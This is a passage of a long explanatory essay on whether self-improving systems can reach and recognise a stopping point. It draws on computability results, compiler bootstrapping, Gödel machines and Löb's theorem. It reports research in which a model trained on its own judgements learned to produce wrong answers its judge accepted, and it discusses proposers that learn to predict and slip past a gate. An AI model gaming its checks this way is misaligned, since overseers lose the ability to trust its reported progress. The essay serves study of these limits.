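# Whether recursive self-improvement can reach a stable stopping point when better detection keeps finding defects

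## What would count as a stopping point for a system that improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system produces a better version of itself, which then produces the next. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky later narrowed the idea to self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, rather than its score at some task, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a strict mathematical form in the Gödel machine, an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

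Whether recursive self-improvement can have a stopping point depends on how strictly the term is defined. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that the system "gets better at getting better", and adds that such a system would in theory escape diminishing returns. He also reports a formal definition by Matthew Mahoney, in which a program counts as recursively self-improving only if it starts an infinite sequence of programs, each an improvement on the one before. A definition like Mahoney's rules out a stopping point, since a process that reached a last version would not qualify. The looser definition, which requires only that each version produce a better next one, leaves the question open.

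Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 26 claimed that the improvement procedure had got better, and only 4 of those compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting points and with the same budget. For most of these systems, the evidence is about improvements to the product and does little to show whether the improvement procedure got better.

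*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 working group whose members soon found that they had to be clearer about whether the term "recursive self-improvement" still applies when people carry out some steps, supply the hardware or approve each change. This matters less for the question of stopping than it might seem, because a process is recursive when the output of one round is the input of the next. A human reviewer changes which defects are found and which changes get through, but the process is still a loop, and one can still ask whether it ends.

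### The loop and its parts

The loop has four parts. A proposer suggests a change to the current version. A detector, which may be a test suite, a human reviewer, a mathematical prover or an AI model, looks for defects. A repair step addresses those defects. A gate then accepts or rejects the result, and whatever it accepts becomes the starting point of the next round. In many systems the detector runs first, so that the proposer can respond to what it finds.

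Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, writes each round of self-improvement as a formula. Φₜ is the robot's library of skills after round *t*, δ is a proposed change, and *G* is the gate. If the gate accepts the change, *G*(δ) = 1 and Φₜ₊₁ = Φₜ ⊕ δ; otherwise the library is unchanged. In Wang's system, a simulated robot attempts a kitchen task, and an evaluator with access to the simulator's internal state judges each step and returns a short diagnosis such as "no grasp contact". A coding agent then writes a repair. The gate first replays the recorded failure with the repair in place, then runs the old and new versions side by side on fresh scenes and on a task the agent never sees.

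Other designs use one model as proposer, detector and gate. In Stroganov (2026), *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, a language model reads its own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), drafts a new one and tests it in conversations. It then either commits the change or declares that it has converged. A weakness in the model's judgement therefore affects all three roles at once.

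### A defect needs a specification

All of these parts need a standard to judge by. A specification states what a system is supposed to do, and a defect is a property of the system that violates the specification, whether or not anyone has noticed it. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) criticizes the usual phrases "program fault" and "program correctness" for leaving out the specification, as though a program could be faulty without one.

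A small example in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) shows why passing a test can't count as a stopping point. A program is supposed to add up the entries a[1] to a[N] of a list whose numbering starts at 0, but it adds up a[0] to a[N−1] instead. With N = 2 and the list 5, 1, 5, the program computes 5 + 1 = 6. The correct sum is 1 + 5 = 6, so the test passes. With the list 5, 1, 2, the program still returns 6, but the correct answer is 3. The program meets its specification only when the first and last entries are equal. Diallo and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a program behaves as specified its competence domain. A program is correct if its competence domain includes every input covered by the specification.

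Suppose a test suite contains only lists whose first and last elements are equal. Every test passes, and the defect is latent, meaning present but not yet found. Someone then adds a list whose first and last elements differ, and a test fails. The program has not changed. The better test suite has changed only what its users know about the program, so a rise in reported defects does not show that the system has got worse. Changing the specification, however, can change whether the program is correct. If the task had been to add up a[0] to a[N−1], the same code would be correct.

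Even when it is clear what it means for a program to have no defects left, the number of defects it has can be unclear. Diallo and colleagues define a fault as a part of the program that one could replace to enlarge the competence domain. By that definition, the summing program has two faults, one in the bounds of the loop and one in the expression that picks the entry to add. Repairing either one makes the program correct, but repairing both makes it wrong again, because the sum then starts at a[2] and runs past the end of the list.

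A self-improving system may also be able to rewrite its own standard. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make this the main distinction of their survey. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "convergent", and improvement that also modifies the criteria "divergent in principle". "Divergent" seems right, because changing the standard can give a version defects it didn't have before, even if its code stays the same. "Convergent" needs more care, because a process can converge without ever stopping.

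### Five outcomes that go by the name of stopping

| Outcome | What happens | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | The loop proposes or accepts no further change | Anything the detector misses |
| Convergence without an end | Quality approaches a limit while changes go on | A shortfall that shrinks every round |
| Recognised completion | The loop ends, and the system can correctly tell that nothing is left to fix or improve | Nothing, under the specification in force |
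| Budget halt | Rounds, time or money run out | Anything |
| Change without gain | The gate keeps accepting changes and quality does not rise | Whatever was wrong before |

Yampolskiy describes a loop that reaches a fixed point, in which a program that optimises other programs for speed runs on its own source code. As an illustration, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The fixed point is a property of the whole loop, not of the program alone, because a different optimiser with a trick the first one lacked might find another 10% in the same code.

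A system can converge without ever reaching a stopping point. Suppose quality is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0, and each round removes half of the remaining shortfall. Quality then goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, and after *n* rounds it is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. Each round still improves the system, so no version is the last, even though the standard is fixed and the versions differ less and less.

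Whether such a sequence appears to stop depends on the detector's precision. The tenth round raises quality from about 0.9980 to 0.9990, a gain of just under 0.001. A gate that cannot measure differences smaller than 0.001 would reject that change, and the loop would stay at 0.998 and appear finished. A more precise detector would let the loop resume improving, so better detection can turn a fixed point back into a process with no last step.

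This kind of halving needs a quantity that can be divided indefinitely, such as running time or the share of cases handled well. Defects come only in whole numbers, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has claimed that their number is finite. If it is right, and every round removes at least one defect and adds none, the count must reach zero.

Recognised completion requires a system both to reach zero defects and to be able to tell correctly that it has. Yampolskiy's example of a finished problem is checkers, which has been completely solved by considering all the options to find an optimal way to play. No later player, however intelligent, can get better results. The exhaustive search behind that solution justifies confidence in it much better than a long run without a lost game would. If the specification also required the fastest possible program, the problem would be unfinished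 again, because a program that plays perfectly might still be made faster.

It is far more ordinary for a run to stop because it has used up its budget. Stroganov's experiments allowed 20 rounds by default, though he manually extended one run of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 101. A run that ends at round 20 because 20 was the limit doesn't show what round 21 would have found, so it isn't evidence that self-improvement levels off.

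Wang's robot kept changing without getting better at its target task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Over 123 rounds, the gate kept accepting new skills and the system kept installing new perception models, but the robot never completed the task. In the last twenty rounds, every fridge scene failed at the same step. By then, one skill, for finding a region such as "the top shelf", had grown to about three thousand lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. According to Wang, the perception models could find shelves but could not identify the top one, so the agent kept writing geometric rules to fill the gap, and these rules fitted particular scenes rather than the meaning of the words.

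This was one long experiment without a control group, and people repaired the test equipment throughout, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It does show that whether a system has stopped changing may depend on whether we look at its code or its behaviour. The code never settled, even though the robot's behaviour on the task had practically stopped changing.

### A compiler that reproduces itself

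Software engineers have a working example of a fixed point that they reach routinely. A compiler is a program that translates human-written source code into the machine code a processor runs. GCC, a free compiler, is itself written in source code and can compile itself. *Makefile Targets*, part of GCC's documentation, describes a default build in three stages, which engineers call a bootstrap.

Write *S* for GCC's source code and C₀ for the compiler already on the machine. The stages are then:

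- C₁ = C₀(*S*): the old compiler builds GCC.
- C₂ = C₁(*S*): the new GCC builds GCC again.
- C₃ = C₂(*S*): that second build does it once more.

Different compilers produced C₁ and C₂ from the same source, so their machine code will usually differ. If both translations are faithful, however, C₁ and C₂ behave alike and must compile *S* to the same output, so C₂ and C₃ are identical. The build procedure compares the two. Once they match, the compiler reproduces itself when it compiles its own source, so every later stage is also the same: C₄ = C₃(*S*) = C₂(*S*) = C₃, and so on.

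The procedure has a set number of stages and one comparison, and a mismatch is a reason to look for a fault, not to keep compiling until the files match. According to GCC's installation instructions, a mismatch normally means the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug. (On a few systems, the comparison is meaningless because the files always appear different.) Unlike self-improvement, the bootstrap never changes the source code *S*. It isolates self-application, the step in which a system's output becomes the system.

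A match is also weak evidence that GCC is correct, because the comparison tests it on only one program, its own source code. GCC isn't written in Fortran, so a bug in how it compiles Fortran could break other people's programs without affecting the comparison.

The GCC project's records show how far a stable release can be from a correct one. The project counts regressions, which are things that worked in an earlier release and no longer do, and ranks them by priority, with P1 the highest. *GCC 16.0.1 Status Report (2026-01-12), Stage 4 in effect NOW* (Biener, 2026) states that the first release candidate appears when no P1 regressions remain, so a candidate can still have other bugs. When the developers froze the branch for release on 22 April, *GCC 16.0.1 Status Report (2026-04-22), branch frozen for release* (Jelinek, 2026) listed 1,008 open regressions, none of them P1. Version 16.1 came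 out eight days later (*GCC 16.1 Released*, 2026).

By 1 July the count had risen to 1,094, according to Biener's *GCC 16.1.1 Status Report (2026-07-01)*, although the branch was open only to documentation and regression fixes. Those fixes may have introduced some of the 86 extra entries, but most seem more likely to have been in the compiler on release day and found during two months of wider use.

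### When the detector goes quiet

If things go well, a loop that finds and repairs defects will reach a round in which the detector finds none. This could mean that the system has no defects left or that the detector is too weak to find those that remain.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced the second situation on purpose. Small language models answered school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and trained on their own verdicts about which answers were right. In the main experiment, accuracy measured against true solutions that the judge never saw was about 20% both before and after training. The share of answers the judge rejected nevertheless fell from 28% to 6%, so someone watching only the judge would have concluded that the system was nearly finished. Training had taught the model to make wrong answers that its judge accepted, and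 the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from roughly 35% to 9%.

Finding no defects is stronger evidence that a system is clean when that catch rate is higher. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a defect, and the detector raises no false alarms but finds a defect, if there is one, with probability *d*. If the detector finds nothing, the probability that the system is clean is 1/(2 − *d*). This is about 91% for *d* = 0.9, but about 53% for *d* = 0.1, barely above the initial 50%. Both detectors return the same empty report, so the report alone doesn't show which probability applies. In a system that improves itself, *d* also changes between versions, so the next version's detector may find defects that the current one missed.

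## Is there always a final version, and could the system recognise it?

A system can correctly report that nothing is left to improve only if some version of it can't be improved. In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for certain tasks no such version exists when the specification asks for the fastest possible program. This result is now known as the speedup theorem.

*Ten Years of Speedup* (Van Emde Boas, 1975) gives the theorem in roughly this form. For any computable function *R* with *R*(*t*) > *t*, however fast it grows, there is a computable function *f* such that every program for *f* can be replaced by a much faster one. On all but finitely many inputs, applying *R* to the faster program's running time gives at most the running time of the original. If *R*(*t*) = 2ᵗ, then where the original takes *T* steps, the faster program takes at most log₂ *T*, so a million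 steps become about 20. The faster program also computes *f*, so it can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end.

This is possible even though no program can take less than one step, because each program has to beat the one before it only on large enough inputs. In a simplified example, let tower(*n*) be a stack of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below, and suppose that on input *x* the programs P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on take tower(*x*), tower(*x* − 1), tower(*x* − 2) steps and so on. On input 4, P₀ takes tower(4) = 65,536 steps, P₁ takes tower(3) = 16, P₂ takes tower(2) = 4 and P₃ takes tower(1) = 2, after which no further improvement is possible. Input 5 leaves room for one more improvement. Since each program is faster than the one before it on all sufficiently large inputs, none is the fastest overall.

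The proof builds *f* by going through the list of all programs. Whenever a program on the list runs too fast, the construction gives *f* a value that differs from the program's output, which rules that program out. Any program that computes *f* must therefore be slow. But each program has to be ruled out only once, so the work of dealing with, say, the first hundred is finite. A faster program for *f* can store the results of that work in a table and skip it, and a program with a larger table can skip more.

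### Better versions that no procedure can find

However, nobody can work out in general how large the table has to be. Some programs are never ruled out, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Blum proved that, for a large enough *R*, no computable procedure turns every program for *f* into one that is faster by the promised amount. Any self-improving system that works on such a function will therefore fail to find the promised speedup for some versions, even though better ones exist. If it stops at one of these, it has reached a fixed point that is not optimal.

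Suppose a system produced an endless series of faster and faster programs for *f*. Van Emde Boas describes an argument by Blum that a single program could generate the whole series, run its members in parallel, and be faster than all of them. The endless series would therefore achieve nothing that one fixed program couldn't. There are also programs for *f* that are faster than this one, and the series never reaches them.

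Better hardware doesn't always help either. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971) point out in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* that for any two computers, however much faster one is, there are functions for which, whatever program runs on the faster machine, some other program finishes sooner on the slower one. They add that not every computable function has this property.

All the programs in Blum's theorem compute *f* correctly. If the specification requires only correct outputs, none of them has a defect and any of them could be the final version. The theorem is about efficiency, so it doesn't affect whether a search for defects can end, unless, under the specification, a program is defective whenever a faster one exists.

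Blum's functions are also very artificial. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) contrasts them with natural computational tasks, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports that many people believe no natural problem behaves this way.

Milder versions may turn up in ordinary problems, however. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (Monroe, 2009) cites a proof that there is no best method of one well-known type for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Monroe also considers whether there is a best algorithm for recognising tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. This is an open question, even if one ignores all but very large differences in speed. A proof that there is no best algorithm would also show that P ≠ NP, probably the most famous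 open problem in computer science, so an answer is unlikely to come soon.

### Final up to a constant factor

One positive result is a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which is close to optimal for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factorising a large number is one such problem, since a proposed answer can be checked by multiplying. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the method runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program that is *l* bits long a share 2⁻ˡ of the time, and checks every answer that comes out. If some 20-bit program can produce an answer that passes the check in *t* steps, Levin's search takes at most 2²⁰ · *t* steps. That is about a million times as long, but the factor doesn't grow with the size of the number to factorise.

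Hutter extended the idea to problems whose solutions are hard to check. His algorithm, *M*, starts from any correct but possibly slow program. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some other program computes the same function within a stated time limit. It spends another 10% working out what those limits are for the input at hand. In the remaining 80% it runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. For every program *p* that has such a proof,

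time of *M* on *x* ≤ 5 · *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ · (time to compute *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ

where *t*ₚ(*x*) is the proven time limit and *c*ₚ and *d*ₚ are constants that depend on *p* but not on the input.

Suppose there is a much faster, undiscovered way to multiply matrices, and its correctness and speed can be proved. On large enough matrices, *M* already takes at most about five times that method's proven time. So on large inputs, no self-improving system could prove itself much more than five times as fast as *M*, even though *M* never rewrites itself. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because *M* ignores programs that can't be proved correct.

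In this sense *M* is a final version, but an impractical one. The constant *c*ₚ more than doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits it includes the factor 2¹⁰⁰¹, a number with 302 digits. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that notation that hides constants can mislead. Many of the improvements engineers care about are reductions in these constants, so a program can be optimal in the theorist's sense and still leave much to improve.

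### Yampolskiy's convergence theory

Yampolskiy suggests that all recursively self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software architecture, whatever they started from. He expects it to resemble a computable version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes ideal decisions but needs infinite computing power. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will probably reach it by different routes. They will then shrink their source code to run faster, until they all arrive at the smallest program with that level of ability.

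Yampolskiy calls this a theorem in the heading but a hypothesis and an intuition in the text, and he offers no proof. He also notes that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments. These exceptions could easily cover most real cases.

The convergence theory is a fairly weak conjecture, and the argument for it has two further problems. It requires the systems to find the smallest program with a given ability, which no general procedure can do. And if ability includes speed, it has no maximum for some tasks, because Blum's speedup theorem shows that they have no fastest program.

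The same paper reports a result by Matthew Mahoney that does have a proof. If a program improves itself without outside input, anyone can reconstruct version *n* from the first version and the number *n* by rerunning the process. Version *n* therefore contains at most about log₂ *n* bits of information that the first version lacked, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. This limits what a closed system can learn, but not how fast it can become or how many of its defects it can repair.

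### No detector can be right about every program

Suppose that a final version exists because the specification asks only for correct behaviour. The system still has to recognise it, and the main obstacle is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts all lists correctly, although it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "sort".

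A sorting program with an extra step illustrates the difficulty. Given a list of *n* entries, where *n* is at least 2, the program first checks whether 2*n* is the sum of two primes, and if not, it returns the list unsorted. It would have passed every test that anyone could have run so far, but it is free of defects only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

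A detector that worked on every program would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that someone could build into a program this way. Those questions include whether any given computation ever halts, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer that for every computation. So no defect detector can be right about every program, however intelligent its designer. There can still be detectors that work on many programs, or that sometimes give no answer.

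### A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate expects

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to self-improvement. In its model, the current system is a program *p*, a proposed replacement is another program *q*, and a gate *V*, which must always reach a decision, accepts or rejects *q*. The model uses the simplest possible score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

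They prove that no gate can be both. Take a current program *p* that scores 0, and let *q* be a program that does the following:

- It runs the gate's code to find out whether the gate would accept *q* as a replacement for *p*.
- If the gate would accept, *q* outputs 0.
- If the gate would reject, *q* outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is not an improvement, but if the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

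Achieving either soundness or completeness alone is trivial. A gate that rejects every change is sound, and a loop that uses it reaches a fixed point in its first round. A gate that accepts every change is complete. More useful gates lie between these extremes. For example, a gate that accepts only changes proven to be beneficial, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is sound but misses infinitely many improvements.

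Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem nearly restates Rice's. Their result on search goes further and bears more directly on stopping. A search procedure only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none, so it doesn't have to judge every candidate. It may even read the code that generates the list.

A self-improving system that reached its final version would search for improvements and report "none found", but no search that always halts and returns only real improvements can be right every time it gives that report. Suppose the list of candidates contains one special program, *q*, followed by endless copies of the current program. *q* computes what the search will return. If the search returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the search returns anything else, *q* outputs 1 and is the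 only improvement on the list. A search that returns only real improvements therefore has to report "none found" here, and it misses *q*.

Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts and is wrong with probability at most 1/3. An ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of tosses, since there are finitely many, and take the more likely decision. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

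These theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since it isn't an automatic procedure in the sense they require. This doesn't show that people would do better. Lu (2026) notes in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that the undecidability of halting doesn't show that people can decide such cases, or that useful self-improvement needs people.

### What a budget restores, and what it hides

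Real systems have time limits, which make an exhaustive search possible. Moser and colleagues consider a search that looks at no more than *B* proposals, limits the time for generating each one, and runs each candidate for at most *T* steps. A candidate now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. Any candidate the search returns scores higher than the current program, and if it returns none, then none of the proposals it could generate in time scores higher.

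The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can grow from round to round, as long as the search can compute them before it starts.

Under a budget, then, a system can correctly recognise that it has run out of improvements. But it recognises this only for the candidates it tried and the score it could measure. Moser and colleagues show how far that score can drift from the real one. They imagine a set of tasks with a time limit on each. In every round the new version speeds up one task enough to meet the limit, but it gives up on another that the old version solved correctly, only too slowly to count. With six tasks, the numbers are:

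| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every change raises the measured score, so a gate that is perfect by that measure accepts all of them, even though the true score falls by half. The example involves no self-reference and no attempt to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues constructed the sequence to show that this can happen, and it doesn't show how often real systems drift in this way.

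In this example, better detection also reopens a search that seemed to be making progress. Someone who tested all four versions with a longer time limit would find that the original was the best. Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time. That would catch losses that appear within the longer limit, but any finite limit could miss losses that appear later.

### Settling without a signal

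A process can also be certain to settle on the right answer without ever signalling that it has done so. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied procedures of this kind in 1965. Such a procedure gives an answer immediately and may change it any number of times, as long as it eventually stops. Putnam called this "trial and error". In 1967 Gold studied learners that see one example after another and propose a rule after each. A learner succeeds if it sticks to a correct rule from some point on, even if it can't detect when it has reached that point.

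Testing software can work in this way. Suppose a program always halts and we can check its output on any single input. A tester goes through all possible inputs one by one, reporting "no defect" until a test fails and "defect" from then on. The report changes at most once and is eventually right whether or not the program has a defect. But if the program has no defect, the tester keeps reporting "no defect" forever, and the tests so far never rule out a failure on the next input.

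The same is true of a loop that repairs the defects it finds. Suppose a program has finitely many defects, the tester eventually reaches an input that exposes each one, and every repair removes a defect without adding any. The loop will then eventually reach a version with no defects, but it will keep testing that version forever, because the tests passed so far don't rule out a remaining defect.

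According to the limit lemma, a classical theorem, trial and error can settle exactly those yes-or-no questions that a program could answer if it could look up whether any given computation ever halts. These include every yes-or-no question an ordinary program can answer and some that no ordinary program can, such as the halting question. Trial and error settles that question by answering "no" at first, running the computation, and changing the answer to "yes" if it halts.

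Lu shows why a signal can't always accompany the final answer. If a procedure could always identify a stage at which the current answer is right, an ordinary program could answer the question by running that procedure and reading off the answer at that stage. No ordinary program can solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists for it, even though the current answer changes at most once. Lu concludes that "a convergence guarantee and a stopping guarantee have different computational content". Someone could therefore know that a self-improving system will settle without knowing when to stop it.

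### When knowledge of the structure makes completion recognisable

A few tests can suffice if enough is known about the problem. Lu gives an example in which a learner has to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher. The rule uses some of the last three binary digits of a number, and outputs 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows all this, but not which digits the rule uses.

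Suppose the learner asks about the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that picks the last two digits fits these answers, but so does one that picks only the third digit from the end. The two rules give different answers for the number 1, so the first three answers don't determine the rule. If the learner asks about 1, 2 and 4 instead, each answer shows whether the rule picks one particular digit. These three answers determine the rule for every number, so the learner knows it can stop.

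This is possible because we know that only three digits matter. Lu proves that no procedure can extract such knowledge from arbitrary code. In particular, no procedure can produce, for every pair of programs that always halt, a finite set of tests certain to expose any difference between them. A self-improving system may therefore be unable to generate a complete test suite for each new version. It can have one if somebody has designed the system so that its structure is known, or if the new code is simple enough to analyse.

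### Ordinary systems are not the worst case

All the impossibility results in this section concern procedures that must work on every program. Moser and colleagues stress that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings. Engineers can often prove that a particular program is correct, and they can choose to write programs for which such a proof is possible. The theorems also don't show how often a gate or detector will fail in practice, because one that was wrong about a single program in a billion would still count as a failure.

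Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with finite memory that never halts must eventually repeat an earlier state, so in principle one can decide whether it halts by watching for a repeat. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. Checking them all is infeasible, and whether there is a shortcut depends on the program.

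The candidate that runs the gate and then does the opposite is contrived, but a milder form of the problem is realistic. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can learn to predict a gate's decisions from its past ones or from a reviewer's comments. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, training on a model's own verdicts was enough to produce wrong answers that its judge accepted.

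For most practical purposes, a stopping rule that is usually right is enough, even if the system can't be certain it has finished. Lu tested several stopping rules in simulation. The hidden rules were of the same kind as in the three-digit example, but with 8, 12 or 16 features, and the aim was to stop asking the teacher once the error rate was at most 2%. Most test inputs came from a narrow, common range, and the rest came from the full range of possibilities.

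Stopping once the predictions stopped changing worked poorly. When a tenth of the inputs came from the full range, it left an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials. Checking the current solution against fresh examples worked much better. Even when 1% of inputs came from the full range, this method stopped in about 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.3%, and its error never exceeded the target. A method that waited until the examples proved the solution correct for every input stopped in only about 5% of those trials within the same limit on examples, because the rare inputs it needed seldom appeared. A learner that knew the structure and could choose its own questions finished every time, using one question per feature.

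## Can a system prove that its own changes are worth keeping?

A gate that accepts only proven improvements never lets a bad change through, as long as its axioms are true. Schmidhuber designed a self-improving system around such a gate in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

The Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can start out as any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for ways to improve the machine's code, including the proof searcher itself. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code and what its designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, which plays the part of the specification. A typical one is the total reward *r* that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

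*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher tests programs that print proofs, and divides its time among them much as Levin's search does. It doubles each program's time limit with each new phase of the search, so every program eventually gets as much time as it needs.

Alongside each proof, the searcher proposes a program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the machine's code. The machine runs *switchprog* only if the proof ends in a "target theorem" of the form

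*u*(run *switchprog* at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep the current code at time *t*₁)

and there is still time to switch before *t*₁. The rewrite may replace any of the software. It may even replace the utility function, if the change scores higher under the old one. A proof doesn't have to work out either utility exactly. To justify making part of the searcher twice as fast, it may be enough to show that the time saved outweighs the time it takes to install the change.

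### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A machine that keeps its current code goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of later rewrites. Suppose a rewrite available now is worth 10 units of reward but would rule out another, worth 50, that the searcher would find next week. Waiting is better, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, under which any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

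"Global" optimality is narrower here than it may seem. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would go on to find in the time and memory available. It also takes the utility function as given, so if the designers wrote the wrong function, the machine will pursue the wrong goal. Finally, it assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true for a rewrite to be beneficial in reality, because a consistent set of axioms can still include a false claim about the hardware.

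The machine also ignores every improvement that it can't prove. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who argues that without a proof, people "cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt unproven changes because the changes did well in tests. A Gödel machine could also rely on tests if its axioms included a good enough statistical model of the environment, since it could then prove that a change is beneficial on average. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model and proof are hard to obtain in practice for a complex learning system.

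The proof search has no last phase, so it never establishes that no provable improvements remain. A year without a target theorem could mean that no better rewrite exists, that one exists but its proof takes longer to find, or that the axioms can't prove it is better. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments, with some utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem. In those cases it keeps its first version forever, however poor that version is.

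The search can end if the task is to repeat the same rewarding action as fast as possible forever. The machine may then prove that it should delete the proof searcher and spend the time on the action. This would be a stopping point, but the proof would show only that further searching isn't worth the time, and a better version might still exist. Schmidhuber calls such environments "uninteresting", and in many cases he expects the machine to keep some form of proof search.

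### Löb's theorem

To prove that a rewrite is beneficial, the machine has to predict what the new version will do, and the new version will also act on proofs. According to Schmidhuber, a single target theorem covers all later rewrites too, since the utility function counts everything that follows. But this makes the theorem hard to prove, because the machine needs grounds for relying on its successor's proofs.

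In 1955, Martin Löb showed that a consistent formal system *T* that includes arithmetic can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that *T* already proves. A system that reasons in *T* therefore can't prove that everything *T* proves is true, which would have been the obvious reason to trust a successor that also uses *T*.

Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". We can construct a statement ψ using the usual methods of self-reference, such that ψ is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".

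- If *T* proves ψ, then *T* also proves that it proves ψ. From these two results it can prove φ.
- *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ". Together with the initial assumption, this gives "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".
- That statement is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. By the first step, *T* proves φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying AI in 2013, and the problem is now known as the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with a simple agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof in *T* that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback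 otherwise.

Anyone who believes the theorems of *T* can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. But the agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs *T* to prove that any action *T* proves to be at least as good as the fallback really is. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it already proves that every possible action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the fallback. So the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

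### Trust that runs out

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker system than the one before. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*₂ can then do the following:

- It trusts proofs in *T*₁, so it approves a successor that acts on them.
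- That successor trusts proofs in *T*₀, so it approves a successor that acts on those.
- The third agent uses *T*₀, which can't prove that its own theorems are true, so the agent can't approve another successor in this way.

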